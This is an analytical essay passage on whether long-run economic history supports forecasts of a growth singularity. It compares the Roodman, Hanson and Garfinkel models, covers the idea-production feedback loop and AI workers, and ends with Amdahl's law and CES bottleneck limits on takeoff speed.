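Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The book is apparently Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which Kremer used for that period. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones acknowledging that they had pulled numbers "out of the sky," though "not often."

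Other data sets can't do much to confirm these figures, because they largely reuse them. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023), a supplement to a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on the atlas for all his estimates before 1500. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) explains that De Long worked out early output from population by assuming a simple relation between population growth and income per person. For dates before 10,000 BC, both Kremer and De Long relied on a 1960 magazine article by Edward Deevey, who later admitted that his treatment was not very professional.

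McEvedy and Jones also often guessed a place's population from what they believed about its economy. A curve fitted to such figures may just reflect the theory of growth used to produce them.

When Roodman tested his forecast with large changes to the oldest figures, the predicted date of the singularity hardly moved, because the modern data largely determine it. This doesn't answer Garfinkel, because only the old figures provide evidence about whether growth accelerated between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

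In his reply to Garfinkel, Christiano shows that the evidence for early acceleration depends heavily on the estimated population in the year 1. If population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000, turning the 4 million people of 10,000 BC into 52 billion by the year 1. Growth must therefore have been slower in the earlier period, which means that it accelerated long before industrialization. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, to 400 million people. That figure isn't absurd, so most of the evidence for early acceleration disappears. Christiano thinks an error of this size is quite possible and provisionally accepts Garfinkel's view of the data.

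Even in figures that show early acceleration, most of the increase comes late. DeLong (2026), in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, puts technological improvement at less than 3% a century before the year 200, 8% a century from 800 to 1600, and 2% a year today. The rate rose at least 2.6-fold between the first two periods and has risen about 26-fold since 1600.

### What archaeologists can add

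Archaeologists can estimate ancient populations without the atlas. They collect charcoal, bones and other remains from a region, radiocarbon-date them, and count how many fall in each period. After correcting for the greater loss of older material, they treat a higher count as evidence of more people.

Most of the population graphs that Garfinkel looked at show a short, steep rise rather than a hyperbola. Researchers often attribute this rise to the start of intensive agriculture in the region. In many of the graphs, population then stays flat or declines. During the few thousand years around each rise, population grew at about the rate usually estimated for the years 1 to 1500, so these graphs give no clear sign that growth was speeding up.

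Christiano was not persuaded, because the steep rises come at different times in different places, and he found that simulations of randomly disturbed but continuous growth produce similar bumps. He also distrusts radiocarbon counts for periods when people were changing how they lived and what they made, since the number of remains per person may have changed too. This is a serious problem because the method's most striking result coincides with the start of farming. Garfinkel himself gives about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data don't help at all in deciding between the two views.

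### Is B above zero?

Garfinkel mostly tested whether the growth rate rose in direct proportion to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1. Roodman objected that this is the wrong test, and Garfinkel accepted the criticism. Any B above zero produces a singularity, and Roodman's estimate is 0.55, so evidence against a B of 1 is not evidence against his forecast.

Garfinkel also estimated B directly from Kremer-style population figures, starting in 10,000 BC and adding later observations one by one. B did not differ significantly from zero until about 1750, although it was significantly below 1 throughout. With data up to 1700, the plausible range ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. If longer intervals count for more, B is significantly positive for most of the period, mainly because of a single observation covering 10,000 to 5,000 BC, when farming began.

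This range is too wide to support a firm conclusion, because it includes both zero and 0.3. With a B of 0.3, an economy growing at 3% a year would become infinitely large in about 110 years.

Adding the modern data makes B clearly positive, but a one-time rise in the growth rate would do the same. Garfinkel gives the example of a population that doesn't grow before 1700 and then grows at a constant 2% a year. A regression on the whole series gives a B significantly above zero, even though growth accelerates only once. For the same reason, other good fits to the full record are weaker evidence than they look. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) concludes that population and output have both grown faster than exponentially for most of known history, and that both are compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. But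 a series whose growth rate jumped once would also grow faster than any single exponential.

Roodman's model provides some evidence of a jump in growth. He tested it by predicting each observation only from earlier ones. If the model is right, the 14 observations should be spread evenly across the percentiles of its simulated paths. World output in 1820, at $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though the data used for those predictions included early industrial growth. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern.

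The break may have come before the factories. Yakovenko's fast population hyperbola began around 1700, and *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about the same time. Naudé derives that date by assuming that humanity had to pass six very unlikely "hard steps", so the agreement may be a coincidence. He also thinks that the economy entered a "growth spiral" afterwards. A sudden break could therefore have started a period of accelerating growth.

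### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson proposes a more definite alternative to the hyperbola, in which the economy has passed through a few *growth modes*, each with a constant growth rate, and has occasionally switched to a much faster one. He fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years, replacing Deevey's figures for the oldest dates with newer ones based partly on genetic evidence.

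To combine two modes, *x* and *y*, Hanson uses the formula

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger *a* makes the switch between modes more abrupt, and an *a* close to zero makes it very gradual. In the best fit, *a* is 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. These values make some sense, because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

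| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed relative to previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The first row is only for comparison, since brain size is not economic output.

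Hanson's modes fit the data much better than a smooth hyperbola. Their average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. But the modes have eight adjustable numbers (three starting levels, three growth rates and two values of *a*), while a hyperbola needs only three. Hanson's comparison is also somewhat unfair to Roodman's later model, which allows for lasting shocks.

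Christiano makes the same complaint about extra parameters in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He adds that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly, and these are the only data Garfinkel considers fairly reliable. Hanson's results support Christiano here. When Hanson added three exponentials, the fit was visibly much worse. He had to either allow a very gradual transition to industry or insert a fourth mode. That mode had a doubling time of 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903, and he found it hard to interpret.

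Garfinkel replied that a transition between two kinds of economy has no reason to look like two exponentials added together. Even after 1500, the population figures for most of the world are rough guesses. The one-off arrival of American crops such as potatoes and maize in Europe, Asia and Africa also probably caused much of the population growth in this period. Garfinkel finds it easy to believe that farming and industrial economies grow differently, because they differ in their energy sources, transport, schooling, finance and attitudes to progress. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all change together.

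The existing data can't settle whether growth accelerates continuously or in episodes. Christiano is probably right that continuous acceleration is the simpler hypothesis, but simplicity counts for less when the economy has changed as much as it has since 10,000 BC. Even Roodman, who built the continuous model, finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes.

Roodman has a different objection to Hanson's growth modes. Taken literally, Hanson's equation implies that industry already existed two million years ago, on an invisibly small scale, and has grown at its present rate ever since. Hanson would presumably reply that a new mode can grow unnoticed inside the old economy for a long time, though not for two million years. He points out that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. He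 also suggests that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

Hanson has also tried to test the modes against prehistory. *Testing My Growth Model* predicts that foraging gave way to farming gradually, without a sudden burst of creativity 50,000 years ago. Archaeologists have since found that people were making stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than previously thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained objects typical of much later villages. Hanson takes these findings as support for his model, but a continuously accelerating economy would also have had gradual beginnings.

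### What the modes imply for the future

If industry gives way to another growth mode, and the speed-up is as large as one of the previous three, the new doubling time will be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. These figures are industry's doubling time of 6.3 years divided by speed-ups of about 250, 150 and 140.

Hanson also gives a hypothetical example of such a change, in which a new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, which would turn growth of 4% a year into 4.24%. If nothing slows it down, the economy grows by a larger factor between 2041 and 2047 than it did in the two million years before. The change would be even faster if the new mode added its output to the old economy. A sector that doubles every two weeks can go from 1% of the size of the rest of the economy to 100% in about three months, which would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's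 definition.

A forecaster who rejects the hyperbola in favour of Hanson's version of history can still expect a very fast takeoff, perhaps faster than Roodman's curve implies. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the view that this century may be unusually important, similarly argues that if future data ruled out continuous acceleration, the best replacement forecast would still include a good chance of explosive growth.

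The two-week figure deserves little confidence, however. It comes from three ratios, one of which concerns animal brains. In Hanson's other fit, which sums four exponentials, the possible doubling times for the next mode are about 0.05 years (under three weeks), 0.1 years, 1 year and 4 years. A four-year doubling time would be extraordinary, but not nearly as sudden as a two-week one.

The timing of the next growth mode is even less certain. If industry lasts for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Comparing industry with the growth of brains gives 2072, and a different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted in 1900. The sum of four exponentials gives 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model gives only 22-fold,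 mostly because it places the arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020.

Hanson's preferred model has the economy speeding up towards a 6.3-year doubling time, or nearly 12% growth a year, and reaching the midpoint of that transition in 2020, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Slow modern growth therefore counts against this model too, though Christiano thinks it counts more heavily against continuous acceleration.

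Garfinkel thinks that a forecaster who was certain that growth came in distinct modes, and knew only that it had jumped twice before, should still put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. Roodman points out that a series of ever faster modes also leads to a singularity eventually. A mode that doubles every two weeks completes ten doublings in 20 weeks. If each later mode also lasts ten doublings but is 150 times as fast as the one before, the next mode takes less than a day, and all the modes after it together take only minutes.

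### The slowdown since the 1960s

Scott Alexander's 2019 essay "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled" plots how long the world economy took to double at various dates. For most of history, the doubling time fell along a fairly straight line, on course to reach zero in the early twenty-first century, but around 1960 it stopped falling.

One reader objected that the shape of the graph depends on its horizontal axis, which shows years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale and so spreads out the most recent decades. Counting back from 2050 or 2100 instead bunches the recent points together, and a straight line passes close to them. Alexander replied with a graph by Christiano that plots doubling time against the size of the economy, without using dates, and shows the same levelling off. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also plots the data this way and finds that growth fell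 well behind the long-run trend during the twentieth century, and that the acceleration reversed over the last 50 years.

Roodman's test agrees, since all four observations of world output from 1990 onwards fall low among the simulated paths.

Population departed from its curve much further than output did. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, by von Foerster's formula, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. On the predicted day, Gibbs (2026) reported in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that many countries were instead worried about too few births. Output growth has held up better, partly because China and other poor countries have been catching up with rich ones, but they can't go on catching up forever.

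The slowdown may not be permanent. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. Christiano thinks several decades of stagnation should make people expect more stagnation, but he still considers renewed acceleration the single most likely outcome. He mainly uses the long record to argue against assuming that the future will resemble the recent past, and this argument requires only that acceleration might resume.

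### How the choice of window decides the forecast

Alexander suggests that an economist in ancient Egypt, medieval Burgundy or Victorian England could have extrapolated the same trend and predicted a singularity in the early twenty-first century. AI Impacts' calculations give less consistent dates. Data from the years 0 to 500 give a date somewhere between 1700 and 2000, data from 500 to 1000 give about 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 give the late twentieth century. These dates are surprisingly close for such old data, but they differ by up to four centuries.

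Extrapolating modern data can produce a forecast with no singularity. Nielsen (2015), in *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth*, used World Bank figures for 1960 to 2014, when the growth rate drifted down towards about 2.5% a year. If it settles there, output will double every 27 years and reach 9.4 times its 2014 level by 2100. Nielsen also fitted a straight line to the growth rates from 1980 onwards. This line slopes downwards, and if the trend continues, output will peak in 2158 at between six and seven times its 2014 level. If the growth rate instead falls with the size of the economy, output will never peak but will level off at less than four times its 2014 level. Nielsen considers both of these projections less likely than steady growth because they ignore part of the data.

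We can fit a hyperbola to a 200-year window using three of Roodman's figures: $0.741 trillion in 1820, $36.8 trillion in 2000 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. The curve has a B of about 0.21 and becomes infinite around 2138. This calculation is rough, but the late date doesn't come from using only three points. The same method applied to 10,000 BCE, 1820 and 2019 gives 2029, which is earlier than Roodman's date.

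| Window | Assumed curve | Forecast for world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–2014 | Growth rate falls steadily over time (Nielsen) | Peaks in 2158 |
| 1960–2014 | Growth rate settles at 2.5% (Nielsen) | Doubles every 27 years |
| 1820–2019 | Hyperbola through three points | Infinite around 2138 |
| 10,000 BCE–2019 | Hyperbola with random shocks (Roodman) | Infinite around 2047 |
| 10,000 BCE–2019 | Exponential | Doubles every 780 years |

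The last row uses Roodman's first and last figures. Output grew 46,000-fold in 12,000 years, an average of only 0.09% a year. Nobody would forecast from this average, because growth is now far faster, but it shows that a longer window does not automatically produce a more explosive forecast. The forecast also depends on the type of curve the forecaster chooses, and over 12,000 years that choice can produce either the slowest growth in the table or the fastest.

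World output doubled about 15 times between 10,000 BCE and 2019. Nearly seven of those doublings came after 1820, and two or three came in the last 60 years, so these decades of steady growth are more informative than their half a percent share of the 12,000-year record suggests. With a B of 0.55, each doubling should take about two-thirds as long as the one before. That effect should have been easy to see by now, but it hasn't appeared. The recent slowdown is therefore fairly strong evidence against Roodman's curve as a forecast for the next few decades.

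Decades of steady growth are weak evidence against a sudden change of growth mode. In Hanson's account, growth is roughly steady for most of each mode, and the next mode is too small to notice until shortly before it takes over. An economist looking back over 60 years of data would see much the same steady growth whether the next mode was five years away or five hundred.

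## The feedback loop behind the curve and the part AI could play in it

We can't tell from a fitted curve whether the slowdown since the 1960s is a pause or the end of the acceleration. The answer depends on why growth accelerated. The usual explanation goes back to the economist Simon Kuznets, who pointed out in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone.

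A larger population comes up with more ideas. Better ideas, such as a new way of rotating crops, let a society produce more. While food is scarce, more output means that more children survive, and the larger population then comes up with ideas faster still. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) thinks this loop probably played an important part in very long-run growth, though not the only part.

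The loop can accelerate because ideas are *non-rival*, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Farmers who each need their own plough can all use the same design. To double output with known methods, a society has to double its farms, tools and workers, but the new farms can use the same ideas as the old ones. If it also doubles its ideas, output more than doubles.

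Kremer tested the theory on five regions that had developed in isolation. If larger populations have more ideas, regions with more people in 10,000 BCE should have had better technology by 1500. Davidson reports that the two rankings match perfectly, which would happen by chance one time in 120. But the more populous regions may also have started with better crops and animals, which would produce the same ranking.

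### The idea equation

The economist Charles Jones put the link between people and ideas into an equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

*A* is the level of technology, meaning how much an economy can produce from given amounts of labour and equipment. *L* is the number of people looking for new ideas, and the constant δ measures how productive they are. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.

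The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the same number of researchers achieves a smaller percentage gain each year, which is what economists usually mean when they say ideas are getting harder to find.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

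g = δ·L^λ·A^(φ−1)

When φ is below 1, the last factor shrinks as technology improves. Growth therefore slows down unless *L* rises fast enough to compensate.

Suppose first that *L* rises with output. Let output be Y = A·L^α, where α is below 1 because the supply of land is fixed. If the population always grows until income per person is back at some subsistence level *c*, then A·L^α = cL, so *L* is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the idea equation makes dA/dt proportional to *A* raised to the power φ + λ/(1−α). Growth is hyperbolic if that power is above 1, which for φ below 1 is the same as

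λ/(1−φ) + α > 1.

Suppose that *L* grows at a fixed rate *n*, whatever happens to output. The growth rate *g* stays constant only if the rise in L^λ offsets the fall in A^(φ−1), which requires g = λn/(1−φ). If technology grows faster than this, A^(φ−1) falls faster than L^λ rises, so growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, the opposite happens and growth speeds up. Technology therefore settles into exponential growth at this rate.

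Finally, if *L* is constant, each doubling of technology takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. Technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

The last column of the table uses an estimate for the US economy from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' 2020 paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?". The estimate corresponds to a φ of about −2.1 if λ is 1.

| Number of researchers | Growth of technology | With λ = 1 and φ = −2.1 |
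|---|---|---|
| Rises with output | Hyperbolic if λ/(1−φ) + α > 1 | Hyperbolic if α is above 0.68 |
| Grows at a fixed rate *n* | Exponential, at λn/(1−φ) | Exponential, at about a third of *n* |
| Constant | Slows down if φ is below 1 | Each doubling takes almost nine times as long as the last |

The same equation can therefore produce explosive growth, steady growth or a gradual slowdown.

### From the loop to the fitted curve

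Roodman gives an example of the first case. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, because the economy has two of every farm and factory. Doubling technology doubles output again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the next generation each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Each input has tripled, so output rises by a factor of 3 × 3, from 4 to 36.

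The table adds a third generation, and a column for the same economy without any technological progress.

| Generation | Each input | Output | Growth in output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1st | 2 | 4 | 4-fold | 2 |
| 2nd | 6 | 36 | 9-fold | 4 |
| 3rd | 42 | 1,764 | 49-fold | 8 |

Output Y in this economy is the square of the input level *x*, and each input grows by the amount of output. In continuous time, dx/dt = x², so dY/dt = 2x·x² = 2Y^1.5. This is the equation of the fitted curve with a growth exponent B of 0.5, and Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from the historical data. Roodman therefore describes the curve as a special case of standard growth models, provided that technology and the other inputs all depend on output.

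Standard models usually predict steady growth because they treat technology differently. In the 1950s, Robert Solow assumed that technology and labour grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Solow's economy can invest in more machines, but each extra machine adds less unless workers and technology keep up. Growth therefore settles at a steady pace that depends only on the two assumed rates.

Roodman sees some merit in Solow's choice, because it left open a question nobody could yet answer and fitted a century of fairly stable growth in industrial countries. Taken literally, though, it means that a society's wealth doesn't affect how quickly its technology improves, even though richer societies spend more on research. Solow also distrusted models in which a quantity reaches infinity within a finite time. He joked that to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas" was quite different from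 passing any bound eventually.

When every input depends on output, as in Roodman's simulations, constant growth essentially disappears. Davidson found a similar problem in many other models of technological progress. They give exponential growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value, just as φ must be 1 if the number of researchers is constant. A 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto avoids this by having new firms appear at just the rate needed to dilute research spending. But it implies that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms, which is hard to believe.

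### How falling birth rates cut the loop

In developed countries, birth rates have fallen since about 1880 even though incomes have risen. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Roodman follows a common explanation that better technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Extra output now makes people richer rather than more numerous, so the last step in the feedback loop is missing.

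This leaves the second case, in which the number of researchers grows for reasons other than output. Davidson gives about a 75% probability to this explanation of the steady growth since 1900, and notes that research effort has grown exponentially while income per person has grown at a constant rate. It also explains why the richest economies don't grow several times as fast as in 1900 even though the world has several times as many people, which might otherwise count against the loop. If φ is below 1, these economies need ever more researchers just to keep growing at the same rate.

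The timing fits fairly well too. Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating soon after their birth rates began to fall, and world output stopped accelerating at about the time world population growth peaked. But a single step up in growth around the Industrial Revolution would also have left growth flat afterwards, so we can't tell from the timing which account is right.

US history is harder to explain. Population growth there fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. Roodman takes this as a reason to doubt that population growth explains steady growth. The most likely explanation is that the number of researchers grew faster than the population because a rising share of people went into research. That share can't keep rising forever, since it can't exceed 100%.

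If this answer is right, the steady growth of the last 150 years is temporary. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century, which will probably slow growth in the number of researchers. Davidson therefore considers stagnation highly plausible if AI doesn't change things. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) also treats population growth as the fundamental driver of long-run growth, although it describes conditions in which technological progress makes up for a shrinking population. Here, unlike in the usual case, the trend gives a faster forecast than the mechanism. Extending the recent trend gives continued growth of about 2% a year, while the mechanism gives a slowdown.

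### How AI workers could close it again

Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. Higher output could then increase the supply of labour again, this time by paying for more robots. More ideas would lead to more output, more output to more AI workers, and more AI workers to more ideas. The number of researchers would rise with output, as in the first case of the idea equation.

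*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates how strong this new loop would have to be. Its condition for hyperbolic growth is the one derived above, except that α now covers everything output can buy, including machines and AI workers. If doubling all of these doubled output, α would be 1. On Bloom's estimate, λ/(1−φ) is about 0.32, so growth would accelerate as long as α was above 0.68. Inputs that money can't increase, such as land, could therefore account for almost a third of production without stopping the acceleration.

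The margin looks comfortable for a modern economy, where land matters much less than it used to. A farming economy that depended on land for a third of its production would have been at the threshold if its ideas had been as hard to find as ours.

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that AI could greatly speed up growth without any new ideas. Their best guess is that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 2023 prices, hardware that could match one worker's brain would cost about $15,000. If AI software used that hardware as well as a brain uses its own computing power, an economy that invested at least 20% of its output in machines and AI workers could grow by more than 30% a year, which is the usual definition of *explosive growth*. Western countries have saved that much of their output in the past. Growth in this model is exponential, but output doubles in less than three years.

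The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, the cost rises to $150,000, and by the same formula the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu expect falling hardware prices to lower this cost. They estimate that prices halve about every 2.5 years, which would make computing ten times cheaper in a little over eight years.

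There is also some doubt about what the extra workers would produce. Doubling the human population can double world output without making anyone richer, because there are twice as many consumers. If AI workers don't count as consumers, all the extra output has to be more or better goods for the same number of people. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this would be harder without faster research, but point out that just raising everyone to the living standards of the richest would multiply output many times.

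They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson gives a more than one-in-three chance that robots like the imagined ones would cause explosive growth. Both estimates leave a substantial chance that other obstacles, such as a few essential tasks that only people can do, would prevent it.

### What the historical trend adds

Even when output buys labour, the idea equation predicts acceleration only if the returns to research and production are high enough. History provides some evidence that they were. If growth accelerated for thousands of years while more output meant more people, the feedback loop must have been strong enough to overcome any increase in the difficulty of finding ideas. Roodman calculates that a B of 0.55 corresponds to a φ of about zero when research is measured in spending instead of people. This would mean that,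 on average over the very long run, a given amount of research spending added about the same amount to technology whether it came early or late.

This evidence is only as reliable as the early population figures, which may not show any acceleration before modern times. It also comes from a period when ideas may have been easier to find. Roodman's method gives a φ of about −3 for the United States between 1930 and 2015, well below the long-run figure.

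The trend can't predict when AI workers will arrive. Roodman's curve reaches infinity around 2047 because it assumes that the loop was still working in 2019, but by then falling birth rates had broken it. Davidson therefore advises against trusting such curves until AI systems can replace human workers. I agree and would treat them as weak evidence about what happens after the loop closes, but not as evidence about when it will close.

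We also can't infer from the trend how fast the new loop would run. A child takes about twenty years to become a worker, whereas a company can copy an AI system as soon as it has the computers to run it. The new loop may be as strong as the old one, but we have no reason to expect it to run at the same pace.

### Ideas getting harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, but the remaining ones are warier and live deeper. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty US-approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry made up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity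 with far more labour and capital.

These figures are good evidence that φ is well below 1, but the models above already allow for that. The chip industry kept its pace by increasing its research effort about eighteen-fold in 43 years, or roughly 7% a year. With AI workers, research effort could grow as fast as the economy could pay for it, and the added research would in turn increase economic output. In Roodman's model, where natural resources account for a tenth of production, this feedback leads to explosive growth for any φ above −9, far below the −3 in recent US data.

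The objection is more serious if φ is still falling, because a value estimated from the last century may then not hold after several more doublings of technology. Davidson also admits that harder research, rather than lower birth rates, might have ended the acceleration, in which case AI workers might not restart it. He thinks this is unlikely because, in the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if output had still produced more people, despite the fall in research productivity. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the same family of models that is in dispute.

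### Delays in the loop

New ideas take time to spread, and new workers and machines take time to produce. In Roodman's example, if the economy reinvested its output continuously and without delay, its inputs would become infinite at the end of the first generation. If it instead reinvests once per generation, its inputs only double in that time and never become infinite, but after four generations output is still more than three million times its starting level.

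Ord proves that if each trip round a feedback loop takes a fixed time, nothing can become infinite by any finite date, however strong the feedback is. Growth can still be faster than any exponential. It could reach infinity by a finite date only if the delay shrank towards zero quickly enough, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

A delay in the feedback loop can determine how long takeoff lasts, even if it can't prevent acceleration. Four cycles of the loop take 100 years if each lasts 25 years, but eight years if each lasts two. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years in building up the stock of AI workers would lower their predicted growth rate only slightly.

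Laws could cause longer delays. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation would hold back growth for several decades, because the gains from AI would be so large. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology to itself. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. But this example mainly shows how hard it is to keep a technology from other countries. A government that wants to slow down AI at home has an easier task, although its rivals may not slow down too.

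### When the loop uses up its resources

A fixed supply of natural resources slows growth in Roodman's model but doesn't prevent an explosion. In the simulation that ended in collapse, the stock of resources renews by 0.1% a year, while production uses up an amount equal to 1% of output. The stock therefore grows as long as output, in the model's units, is less than a tenth of the stock. Once economic growth accelerates sharply, depletion quickly overtakes renewal.

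The danger is hard to see in advance because resources have an exponent of only 0.1 in the production formula. Losing half of them reduces output by just 7%, which a fast-growing economy would soon make up. But the formula multiplies the inputs together, so if resources fall to zero, output does too, no matter how much technology and labour the economy has.

Even a real limit might come too late to keep takeoff slow. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that arguments from physical limits rarely estimate how much growth could happen before the limits are reached. If output could grow tenfold before energy or materials ran short, it could grow at 30% a year for almost nine years.

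## How the slowest steps limit the speed of the whole

Physical limits may come too late to slow a takeoff, but the slowest steps in a process can limit its speed from the start. Most work has several steps, and AI may speed up some of them far more than others. Charles Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. As the fast steps speed up, the slow ones take up a growing share of the total time. Many mechanistic models that predict a slow takeoff rely on this effect.

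### Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the simplest case in 1967, in a short paper about running programs on several processors at once. Suppose that a share *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

In a hypothetical AI research project that lasts 100 days, researchers spend 90 days writing code and analysing results, and 10 days deciding what to try next. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, which is 5.3 times as fast as before. If AI makes it a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if the first part becomes instantaneous, the 10 days of decisions remain, so the project can be at most ten times as fast. In general, the maximum speedup is one divided by the share of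 the original time spent on work that AI doesn't speed up.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has applied the law to jobs. It implies that even if AI automates most of a job, the part left to people becomes the constraint (Fortune, 2026).

Small amounts of work that AI can't speed up matter most when a forecast involves very large speed-ups. AI 2027, a forecast of rapid AI progress, predicts that AI will eventually speed up AI research about 2,000-fold. The post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that this research includes many activities, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. If AI doesn't help with activities that make up 1% of the work, progress can be at most 100 times as fast. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, that share would have to be below 0.05%.

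Adding more AI researchers doesn't necessarily help with the slow steps either. The idea equation allows for duplicated work, but it assumes that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that this works only as far as the researchers can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

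### When one input can partly replace another

Under Amdahl's law, the project needs the same amount of every step as before. In practice, people can often use more of whatever is cheap and less of whatever is scarce. Economists describe this with the *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) production function. For two inputs *K* and *L*, output is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

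Here *K* is the input that stays fixed, such as human decisions, and *L* is the input that AI makes abundant. The number α is the share of *K* in production at the start, when *K*, *L* and output all equal 1.

The *elasticity of substitution* σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *K* becomes 1% more expensive relative to *L*, a producer who wants to keep costs down will use about σ% less *K* relative to *L*. The inputs are useful only in fixed proportions when σ is 0, like left and right shoes, and are almost interchangeable when σ is very large.

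Amdahl's law is the case σ = 0.5. This makes ρ equal to −1, so with *K* fixed at 1 the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (α + (1 − α)/L).

Writing 1 − p for α and *s* for *L* gives Amdahl's formula.

The CES function also shows what happens when *L* becomes unlimited. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. Only the first term remains, and output approaches a ceiling of

α^(1/ρ) = α^(σ/(σ−1)).

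If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^α·L^(1−α), which grows without limit as L does. Output has no ceiling for larger values of σ either. The table shows output for α = 0.5.

| σ | *L* doubles | *L* grows tenfold | *L* grows 1,000-fold | *L* is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 1.40 | 2.77 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 31.6 | No ceiling |

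The steps in Amdahl's example can't replace each other at all, yet his law corresponds to σ = 0.5 in the CES formula above. This is because the formula keeps *K* fixed, while the researchers in the 100-day project move the time they save to the slow step. If people and money can move freely to the slow part, the ceiling rises by a factor of 1/α to α^(1/(σ−1)), and Amdahl's law becomes the case σ = 0.

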